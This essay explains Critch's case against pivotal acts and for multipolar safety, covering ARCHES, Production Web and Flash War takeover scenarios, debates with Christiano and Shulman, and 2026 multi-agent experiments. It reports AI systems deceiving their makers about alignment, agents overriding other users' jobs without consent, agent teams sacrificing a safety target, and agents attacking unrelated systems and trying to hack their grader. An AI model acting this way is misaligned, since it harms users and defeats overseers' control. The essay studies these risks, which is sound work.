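# Andrew Critch's critique of pivotal acts and his case for multipolar pivotal processes

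## Pivotal acts, takeoff speed and the ARCHES report

A pivotal act is a single large action, by one person, institution or AI system, that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. The term comes up in writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI could cause human extinction. It is used mainly by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity needs such an act to survive the arrival of very capable AI, but Andrew Critch disagrees. Critch is a mathematician who worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a research fellow at MIRI, and later joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Between 2020 and 2022 he argued that planning a pivotal act is itself dangerous, that many interacting AI systems could cause a catastrophe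 with no single culprit, and that safety should come from many institutions acting together. He began with *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report published in June 2020 and written with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher now at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

Both sides share some vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to someone else's values, whether those of a user, a company or humanity as a whole. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to overwhelming power. A fast takeoff takes perhaps weeks, and a slow one takes years. A unipolar world has one dominant AI-enabled power, and a multipolar world has several. Takeoff speed and the number of dominant powers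 are separate matters, but a fast takeoff makes a unipolar world more likely because the first project to get through it gains a lead that others have no time to close.

### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

The usual reference for the term, and probably its earliest full explanation, is *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky explained alignment theory. The term originally covered both good and bad events, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good ones, and the entry now defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term spread late, and the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* reports that its author first heard it discussed in 2020, and much more after MIRI released a set of conversations with other researchers in 2021.

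Yudkowsky calls the definition "guarded", meaning that people will want to stretch it and should not. He worries about someone who wants a grant for AI safety, writes about robotic trucks and unemployment, and then argues that unemployment strains relations between countries, which could feed an arms race, which could affect the risk of extinction. Almost anything is relevant by that standard. He compares the development of AI to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, with red aces good for humanity and black ones fatal. A card that turned the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be, though it would be very welcome. Curing cancer would not be pivotal, nor would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Copying fifty researchers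 into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would be, because they could do centuries of work on alignment while little time passed for everyone else.

Arbital's definition doesn't require the act to have a single actor, and a world government that monitors dangerous technologies appears there as a borderline case. Critch (2022) stresses the single actor, objecting in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* to getting the whole change "from a single agent-like entity". Some of the later disagreement depends on this difference.

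The best-known version of the argument appeared in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Yudkowsky begins by arguing that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. If the big actors all hold back, they only delay the danger, since weaker and weaker groups become able to do the same thing. The one exception he allows is a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

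If that is right, the leading group achieves nothing by building a weak and harmless system. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is harmless too, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless follower, from destroying the world six months later. So while only one group or a few have AGI, somebody has to use it to stop the rest.

A "pivotal weak act" would be weak enough to be safe and strong enough to prevent any other dangerous AGI for a year or more, yet out of reach for people today without AI. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists and sees no reason why one should. He argues that the rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try, so stopping them takes an AI that finds plans its makers could not have found. The makers could not properly check those plans either, because an AI whose every move they understood in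 advance would be weaker than they are in that domain. The AI therefore has to be powerful enough to kill everyone, and its makers have to align it well enough on the first real attempt that it does not. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for this alignment and would accept an AGI that carried out its task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", using nanomachines that seek out the chips. He does not advocate it. He describes it as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need, and chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of ideas people will discuss politely. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether the method would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he finds that many proposals fail.

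Critch quotes the passage on weak acts and agrees with it, but takes it as a reason why nobody should attempt a pivotal act alone. The argument's first premise, that ordinary politics cannot stop AI development, is more open to challenge. If governments could enforce a halt, no laboratory would need to carry out a pivotal act by itself. MIRI has since put its effort into the exception that Yudkowsky allowed, and now calls for a stop to AI development until researchers have solved alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, proposes a treaty for this purpose.

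### What takeoff speed changes

Yudkowsky expects AI capability to rise quickly and cites two precedents in *AGI Ruin*. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. By his account, humans spent the first 40,000 or so of 50,000 years without farming, then produced most of their technology in one burst. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise it at any speed, whereas it can't practise running a country or a chip factory that way. The human precedent is a single case, as Yudkowsky notes, so it is limited evidence for any particular timetable.

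A fast takeoff creates both the opportunity to perform a pivotal act and the pressure to do so. Suppose a laboratory's AI goes from human level to overwhelming power in three weeks. For a while, only that laboratory can stop the others. Governments have had no time to pass a law or sign a treaty. The next laboratory may be months behind with an unaligned system, so the first can either act or wait and hope.

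If the same transition takes several years, rivals and states will have AI nearly as strong as the leader's, so no one group could burn everyone's GPUs against their resistance. There will also have been years for weaker systems to cause accidents and for legislators to respond. A pivotal act is then harder to carry out, and there are more alternatives to it. Yudkowsky's opening premise still holds, because ever weaker actors still become able to build something lethal, only later. Institutions have more time to act, but they may not use it well.

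### Prepotence and delegation

Critch and Krueger wrote the ARCHES report for AI researchers who already worried about extinction and wanted to know what to work on. They go through 29 research directions, from tools for inspecting neural networks to methods for learning social norms, and describe how each might help and how it might backfire. They do not present their scenarios as forecasts or rank the directions.

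Their central term is prepotent AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would satisfy two clauses:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed to try. Changing the form of the impact does not count as stopping it.

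A machine can meet both clauses without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger list three abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than civilization can respond, or persuading nations to hand over their resources. They point out that a virus can kill a much more intelligent organism because it only has to beat the immune system. They also define "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, cooperating or not, so an economy of machines can be prepotent even if no single machine in it is.

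ARCHES calls prepotent AI misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment, and argues that this is the likely result unless people work hard to prevent it. Human bodies need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can run on Mars, so most ways of remaking the Earth would eventually break one of the conditions humans need. ARCHES calls this the human fragility argument and goes on to ask "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" Yudkowsky's sponge suggests one answer, which is that building beneficial, stoppable AI leaves the next group free to build prepotent AI.

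People hand tasks to machines, and Critch and Krueger sort the arrangements by how many parties stand on each side, humans first:

- **Single/single:** one human stakeholder and one AI system. The stakeholder may be an institution, if it is united enough for the AI to treat it as one person.
- **Single/multi:** one stakeholder and several systems. New problems already appear here. One doctor can safely take a sick day, but a hospital cannot have all its doctors take the same one, and a shutdown procedure that is safe for one machine can likewise be unsafe for a network.
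- **Multi/single:** several stakeholders and one system, as when a committee oversees an AI that distributes electricity.
- **Multi/multi:** several of each. Two self-driving cars that meet on a road, with a passenger in each, are a small case.

Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with single/single delegation, roughly what people mean by aligning one system. Critch and Krueger regard it as the first and simplest prerequisite, without which delegation involving more stakeholders or systems is unlikely to go well. They doubt that the world would stay in the single/single arrangement for long. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone learns to make one powerful AI system serve one stakeholder effectively, incentives will likely exist for more stakeholders to share control of it, for others to replicate it, or both. They describe four pathways. Outsiders will want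 to own or help control anything so consequential. The creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never settled the question because they doubted it would work. The creators can also make money by selling copies. Other research groups, having seen what is possible, have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own.

That last pathway is very nearly the premise Yudkowsky opened with two years later. He infers that the leader must act before others catch up, while Critch and Krueger infer that researchers should learn beforehand how multiple owners and AI systems can coexist safely. The pathway through disagreement among the creators is awkward for anyone planning a pivotal act, because the plan depends on the team staying in agreement just when the stakes have risen.

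A success in single/single research can even do harm in such a world. It could lead several companies to release systems that each serve their own customer well before anyone has studied how those systems will affect one another. It could also make competing developers more willing to deploy.

### Three views of coordination

Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how people would manage this crowded world. On the optimistic view, future institutions will coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, and either never build prepotent AI or keep it safe. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to ban the production of CFCs, after scientists discovered in 1973 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. On the pessimistic view, people will struggle unless someone has prepared technical methods for multi/multi delegation in advance.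 Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. AI that affected far more of life than share prices could produce much larger surprises of this sort.

Neither example settles much. The Montreal Protocol took fourteen years and dealt with one family of chemicals, so it is encouraging if takeoff is slow but close to irrelevant if takeoff lasts a month. The flash crash illustrates speed well, but trading programs do one narrow thing. Critch and Krueger take a third, precautionary view, because they think pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. They make a value judgement, not a forecast, that researchers would be wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before they need the answers in an unstable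 world.

### How the catastrophe might come about

The report classifies the ways humanity might deploy misaligned prepotent AI by what the developers knew and intended. Type 1a covers cases where no single team is responsible. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A runs an AI that manages a system for developing other machine-learning programs. The AI is not prepotent because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system discovers it, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Some members of each group might even have foreseen this and carried on, much as countries keep emitting carbon. As a remedy, Critch and Krueger suggest that trusted bodies assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

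Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, is a social condition that can lead to type 1a. In the scenario, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. These corporations spread to manufacturing, then to mining, drilling and forestry, and outcompete the firms that people run. If some group of them can sustain and expand an economy without humans, humans have nothing left to trade and so no leverage. The machine economy is then prepotent as a whole, and its waste and resource use threaten human life by default, because no one in particular was in charge of making it safe. Critch expanded this scenario into his "Production Web" stories in 2021.

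Both sides worry that AI systems could cooperate with each other and exclude humans. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and says they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about their code. Critch and Krueger had already raised the concern that a highly cooperative machine economy might shut people out, since humans cannot open up their minds for inspection as programs can. They made the problem the last of their 29 research directions, while Yudkowsky treats it as a reason to give up on multipolar schemes.

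Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, is the closest match to a pivotal act. Critch and Krueger imagine a team that builds an AI it knows or suspects to be prepotent, intending to use it for some "positive and permanently transformative impact on the world", and that overestimates how well it has aligned the system. The system might deceive the team about its alignment. A team planning to burn all GPUs would fit this description, though type 1c also covers teams that don't want to stop anyone else. Yudkowsky would probably not deny the risk, since most of *AGI Ruin* is a list of reasons to expect that mistake. He disagrees with Critch about whether humanity has a safer option.

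### Sharing control

In the seventh section of the report, Critch and Krueger argue that developers race partly because whoever finishes first decides how the technology gets used. As a safer option, engineers might design a powerful system to take in the beliefs and values of several parties, who would then have less to lose by coming second. Two institutions might also trade vetoes, so that each has some direct control over how the other uses a new technology.

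Shared control should also discourage risks that only one group has reason to take. One group might accept some chance of human extinction to advance a political aim. A second group with different aims would bear the same risk without wanting the result, so putting both in charge gives public safety two advocates. Critch and Krueger suggest letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. They acknowledge that institutions that collaborate can collude against the public or fall into groupthink, and that one institution's failure can spread to the others. Members of a large committee can also each assume that safety is someone else's job, and companies that share control may face antitrust problems.

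ARCHES proposes "existential safety systems", organizations of people and automated tools whose main purpose is to protect the whole public. They might watch for factories able to make destructive technology, warn of coming conflicts, or order dangerous AI systems to shut down. Such an organization would do some of what Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act to do. Critch and Krueger recognize that its power would invite misuse. Countries would demand a say in running it, so it might never be created if they could not agree on terms.

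## How competing AI systems could cause extinction with no one in charge

ARCHES had described how automated corporations might push people out of the economy, a risk it labeled type 2b. On 31 March 2021, Critch published a fuller account, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction even though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

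A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a social process that continues in the same direction no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the way and the people behind follow, but anyone can end up in front, so the process is agnostic about who does what. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one AI company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face.

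Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. To understand this kind of market failure, he would check for monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any particular firm did.

### The Production Web

In the first story, version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't adopt it become less competitive, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

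The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. They include mines, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm adds an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. People enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the facilities too much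 to shut them down, and the facilities are well defended. The companies eventually use up or destroy so much farmland, drinking water and oxygen that nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details of the story. In version 1b, the software automates engineering first and management later. In version 1c, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries either relax theirs too or become less important. People ask for a shutdown, but governments find that it would take a civil war.

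Version 1d is much faster. A fictional company, CoinMart, releases open-source bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that make deals and collect income by themselves. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they do business with almost every major company. They give away houses and run anonymous news sites that make people feel humanity has "won the lottery". In the second year, three of the DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day.

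In all four versions, automation rises, human control shrinks, and people die because they lack things that machines do not need. The shared outcome illustrates robustness but does not demonstrate it, because Critch wrote all four endings. One commenter objected that the stories depend on a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change available. The commenter argued that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

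### Competitive pressure and deterrence

Critch argues that a robust process usually has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects a system after a disturbance, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that keeps a slow human step in management, engineering or banking loses business to one that has removed it. Someone who notices this loop can therefore predict that machines will take over all three, even without knowing which will come first.

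Critch sees two complementary ways to intervene. Developers can give each AI system strong preferences against marginalizing or killing humans, and society can reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both arguably necessary. He admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure is tolerable in any given industry, and he deliberately concentrates on problems before solutions. He also thinks some robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) are good, and endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for companies to compete at supplying AI regulation.

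His "Flash War" has a different loop, in which countries deter major threats with major threats of their own. Two countries build AI to monitor each other's arsenals. In one version, each system automatically retaliates with annihilation. In the other, human delegates watch the system's output under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. Better sensors would make a malfunction less likely, but it is lethal only because each side has promised annihilation. The version with humans also depends on the delegates obeying. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a missile warning as a false alarm, so keeping people involved can matter more than the story suggests.

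Critch holds that RAAPs can arise in both slow and fast takeoffs, because they depend on how the parties interact rather than how quickly each one acts. His case does require several parties to go through the takeoff at about the same time, which is less likely in a fast one. In scenario 1d, CoinMart's open-source release ensures that they do.

### The objection that this is ordinary misalignment

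Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano replied that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories are each misaligned in the ordinary single-system sense, because they do not do what their own users and owners want. Christiano asked why any company would be "maximizing production" if its AI served its shareholders. Such a company would still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then give its owners the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it had to build factories. The AI would also have good reason to explain to the board where things were heading.

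Kosoy granted that AIs loyal to different users might harm each other's users, much as herders harm each other by overgrazing a common. But she argued that people with loyal AIs could ask them to design more cooperative ones, and that even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought there was some small chance their peers would do the same.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He wrote that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as 1, because 1 to the power of a million is still 1 but 0.9999 to the power of a million is not. The latter is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. The calculation applies to a process in which each of a million steps loses 0.01% of the remaining alignment and nobody ever makes a correction. Regular correction would stop the losses from compounding, so the outcome depends heavily on whether boards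 keep correcting their AIs.

Critch thinks company boards would stop overseeing their AI chief executives. In his account, the board at first meets the AI for regular "alignment check-ins". These meetings slow the company down while its rivals are cutting theirs, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each AI obeys its instructions throughout. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a bargain, partly because of antitrust law.

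Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree but still called this system misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Another participant suggested that they disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can do one in a couple of days, the AI was nearly aligned and competition caused the harm, but if it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the AI was badly misaligned all along.

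A firm can also act against its owners' interests without any AI. One commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company the shareholder has invested in. An AI that faithfully maximized the share price would harm shareholders in both ways.

A week later Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which continued human oversight keeps AI systems in check for a while and then fails catastrophically. Rohin Shah, who reviewed both stories in his Alignment Newsletter, thought each requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and becomes implausible if either is fixed. Critch agreed. But he thought technology companies would work on alignment anyway and wanted new researchers to study how AIs and their owners bargain, while Shah and Christiano gave more weight to alignment.

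### How fast careful owners would lose ground

The Production Web also requires firms that care about people to lose to firms that don't. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose the average party reinvests 99% of its income while one party reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that the generous party's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

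A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If growth is proportional to saving, then while the economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the generous party grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, and its share falls to about 69% of its original size. For the share to fall to a hundredth, the economy would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁹. The loss is slow relative to growth but not necessarily in years, since an economy that doubled every year would grow 10,000-fold in a little over thirteen years. Christiano added that ordinary taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

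Critch accepted that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about an early advantage in speed. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture that favours efficient business above everything else develops within A, too gradually to prompt the leaders of the two cultures to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, so A begins to threaten B, and B lets a similar subculture develop. Critch also thought that groups with simple, shared values such as maximizing production might cooperate more easily than groups with many different values.

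Christiano could not see why the producers would cooperate so well. An American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose money and disappear, while one that sold them at a good price would be doing what its American owners wanted. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but such a deal could also benefit their owners. Critch's argument needs an advantage that firms can get only by neglecting people, and in the savings model any such advantage is at most four percentage points of income. The best candidate in his stories is giving up human check-ins, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much time that would save.

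### Whether governments would stop it

Carl Shulman, another participant, doubited that the great powers would let the process continue. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's more than $130 trillion in output, and China produced over $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about the coming disaster, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. There are few enough great powers to bargain with one another, and they could coerce other countries. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone blocked them.

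In reply, Critch put the odds of a race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures each give up control of their technology step by step until humanity dies out against its will. He put the odds of a unipolar takeover of the world at about 3% at most. He would have given much higher odds for both three years earlier, but lowered them because computer scientists had begun to discuss such outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These are his personal betting odds, not estimates from a model.

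Another commenter described a "Flash War" scenario in which nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Leaders overrate their AI's military judgement because it performs so well in other areas. The AI recommends hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman thought it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly, and he expected an AI that powerful to forecast the danger. His argument is strongest against a slow decline that advisers can see coming, and weaker if the systems are poor judges of their own competence.

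### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, returned to the subject in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people to function. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour equals about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces soldiers, people lose this leverage even where they can still vote.

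Remedies in one area can weaken people's position in another. If the state redistributes AI profits to people without jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that all this can happen while each AI system does what its operator specified, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument avoids part of Christiano's objection. Even if every firm's AI is loyal and pays shareholders every dollar they are due, people who own no shares, and whose work nobody needs, have no influence over the firm. Shulman's point is harder to avoid, because leaders want to stay alive whether or not they need workers' taxes. That motive would protect people from extinction better than from a permanent loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that lost influence could lead to extinction if machines outbid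 humans for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. This is the weakest step in their argument, since keeping people alive would cost a vast machine economy very little, and only some of its owners would need to be willing to pay.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, proposes that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AIs. If those teams outcompete others by being more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still nominally do it.

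In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, perhaps before the technology arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution and argue that AI surveillance could defeat both. But resistance could start before that surveillance exists. It could also lead to war, so adding conflict to the theory does not necessarily make the future safer.

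A LessWrong commenter argues, much as Shulman does, that people with good AI advisers could vote to change course and that courts could restrain organizations that went astray. Another writer disagrees, calling this type of objection good but answering that competition operates on many levels at once. This writer imagines a government whose slightly superhuman AI receives muddled instructions about world peace and national interest, while factions compete to rewrite them.

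### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Critch's argument depends on a smaller claim, that AI agents which behave well alone can do badly together. Two experiments from autumn 2026 test this claim. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users share a scarce resource. They compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five recent models.

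In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

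The results varied with the task. In a simulated clinic where patients' details arrived in pieces, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator. Across all the clinic scenarios, stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. When agents placed group orders, the agent that checked out had often not yet read the message with another user's request. When checkout was blocked until that agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were just run again.

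This supports Critch's claim that loyalty to individual users does not ensure a good result for the group, and that changing the rules can help more than changing the agents. It does not support his picture of machines that bargain very well with one another, because these agents mostly stalled, missed messages or got in each other's way. They also could not grow richer from one run to the next or decide how much human oversight to keep, so the experiment leaves out the selection that leads to human extinction in the Production Web scenario. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a team lead, which helped in some settings, may not exist where systems arise on their own.

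In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict of interest. A project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The experiment tested which goal the agents would sacrifice, since meeting both was impossible. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the safety target would already cost about $1,445 per patient.

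Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, so greater capability did not consistently make teams better or worse.

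The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. ARCHES had warned of the same thing in large human committees. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less in the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have both a written safety specification and one agent that had authority over the whole program.

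All nine agents had the same goal and no rivals, so Srinivasan and colleagues did not test competitive pressure. Their remedy also depends on a manager who can give one agent power over everyone's work, and competing companies and states have no such manager.

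## Critch's argument against planning a pivotal act

Competing AI companies have no common manager, so some people worried about extinction have concluded that the first company with a safe AGI should take on that role by force and shut down everyone else's projects. Critch responded in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard the idea from dozens of people in and around effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements in which concern about AI risk is common. Some were joking, but he says at least a dozen defended it seriously when he pressed them.

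Critch's objection covers fewer actions than Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. He objects to shutting down other projects "forcibly", by which he means violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes sabotage and media campaigns to close competitors, even if nobody gets hurt. His objection doesn't apply to copying fifty researchers to speed up alignment work, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a pivotal act.

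### The three-step argument

Critch sets out the reasoning he rejects in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group, once it trusts its AGI to follow instructions, should use it to destroy the hardware of the other groups.

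He accepts the first two steps, though in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because the original wording suggests that stopping the others is the first group's job. He denies that the third step follows. A lab with AGI does not have to use it directly against its rivals. Well before it has AGI, the lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. Critch does not want to leave regulation to governments alone, and expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

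Critch is right that the third step doesn't follow from the first two, which establish only that somebody has to stop the other projects or make them safe. The third step also requires that nobody else will do it in time, and that the attempt would do less harm than holding back. Yudkowsky argues at length for the first of these premises, so Critch has found a gap that his opponents think they can fill. Critch's alternative also needs more time than a fast takeoff would leave.

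One commenter asked why Critch had granted the second step. The commenter argued that a leading project with safe AI could help people survive attacks by other AIs, such as by deploying vaccines against new viruses. It could also threaten to shut down only those AIs that tried to harm people, and help rivals reach compromises. The commenter later conceded that safety work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one. Critch and Yudkowsky both think the other projects would have to stop, but they disagree about who should stop them.

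### Harms of the act and harms of the intention

Critch objects to the act itself because invading other people's property is already dangerous without AGI, and using AGI adds the danger, described in ARCHES, that the system is less well aligned than its makers believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a smaller failure of this kind. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. These agents were much weaker than an AGI, and nobody had certified them as safe enough for a pivotal act. But a lab planning such an act would have to rely on its own judgement that its system would attack only the intended targets.

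The other harms begin as soon as a lab adopts the plan, even if it never builds AGI. The lab needs staff who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust each other and neighbouring institutions, and he expects those institutions to stop cooperating with them. As the lab grows and people leave for other jobs, an "us against the world" attitude becomes harder to sustain, and a new employee with an ordinary outside opinion starts to look like a possible defector. If the team does get a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, and they may act rashly. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against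 the company.

A plan to disable all rivals does two further harms to the whole industry. It makes the contest winner-takes-all, and competitors take more risks because losing would mean losing both their say over the future and the chance to try their own ideas about safety. Rivals may also fear for their physical safety, since an operation against their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch thinks this fear leads to haste too.

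The harms Critch predicts inside the lab require only that it adopt the plan and hire for it. Racing and fear also require rivals to hear of the plan and believe it might work. Critch expects them to hear of it because employees change jobs. But AI companies also race for money and prestige, so the plan is responsible only for the racing it adds, which Critch does not estimate. He relies on reasoning and his own experience of people in the field, and has no data comparing labs that adopted such a plan with labs that did not.

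### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch separates two ideas about using force against dangerous AI. Idea A, "for 'Alright'", is that humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is developing one unsafely. Idea B, "for 'Bad'", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. He agrees with A because a method aimed only at hardware would do less damage to everything else than explosives or mass manipulation would. He rejects B because, as explained above, the developers would be competing with the people they might attack and would own an AI that might be misaligned.

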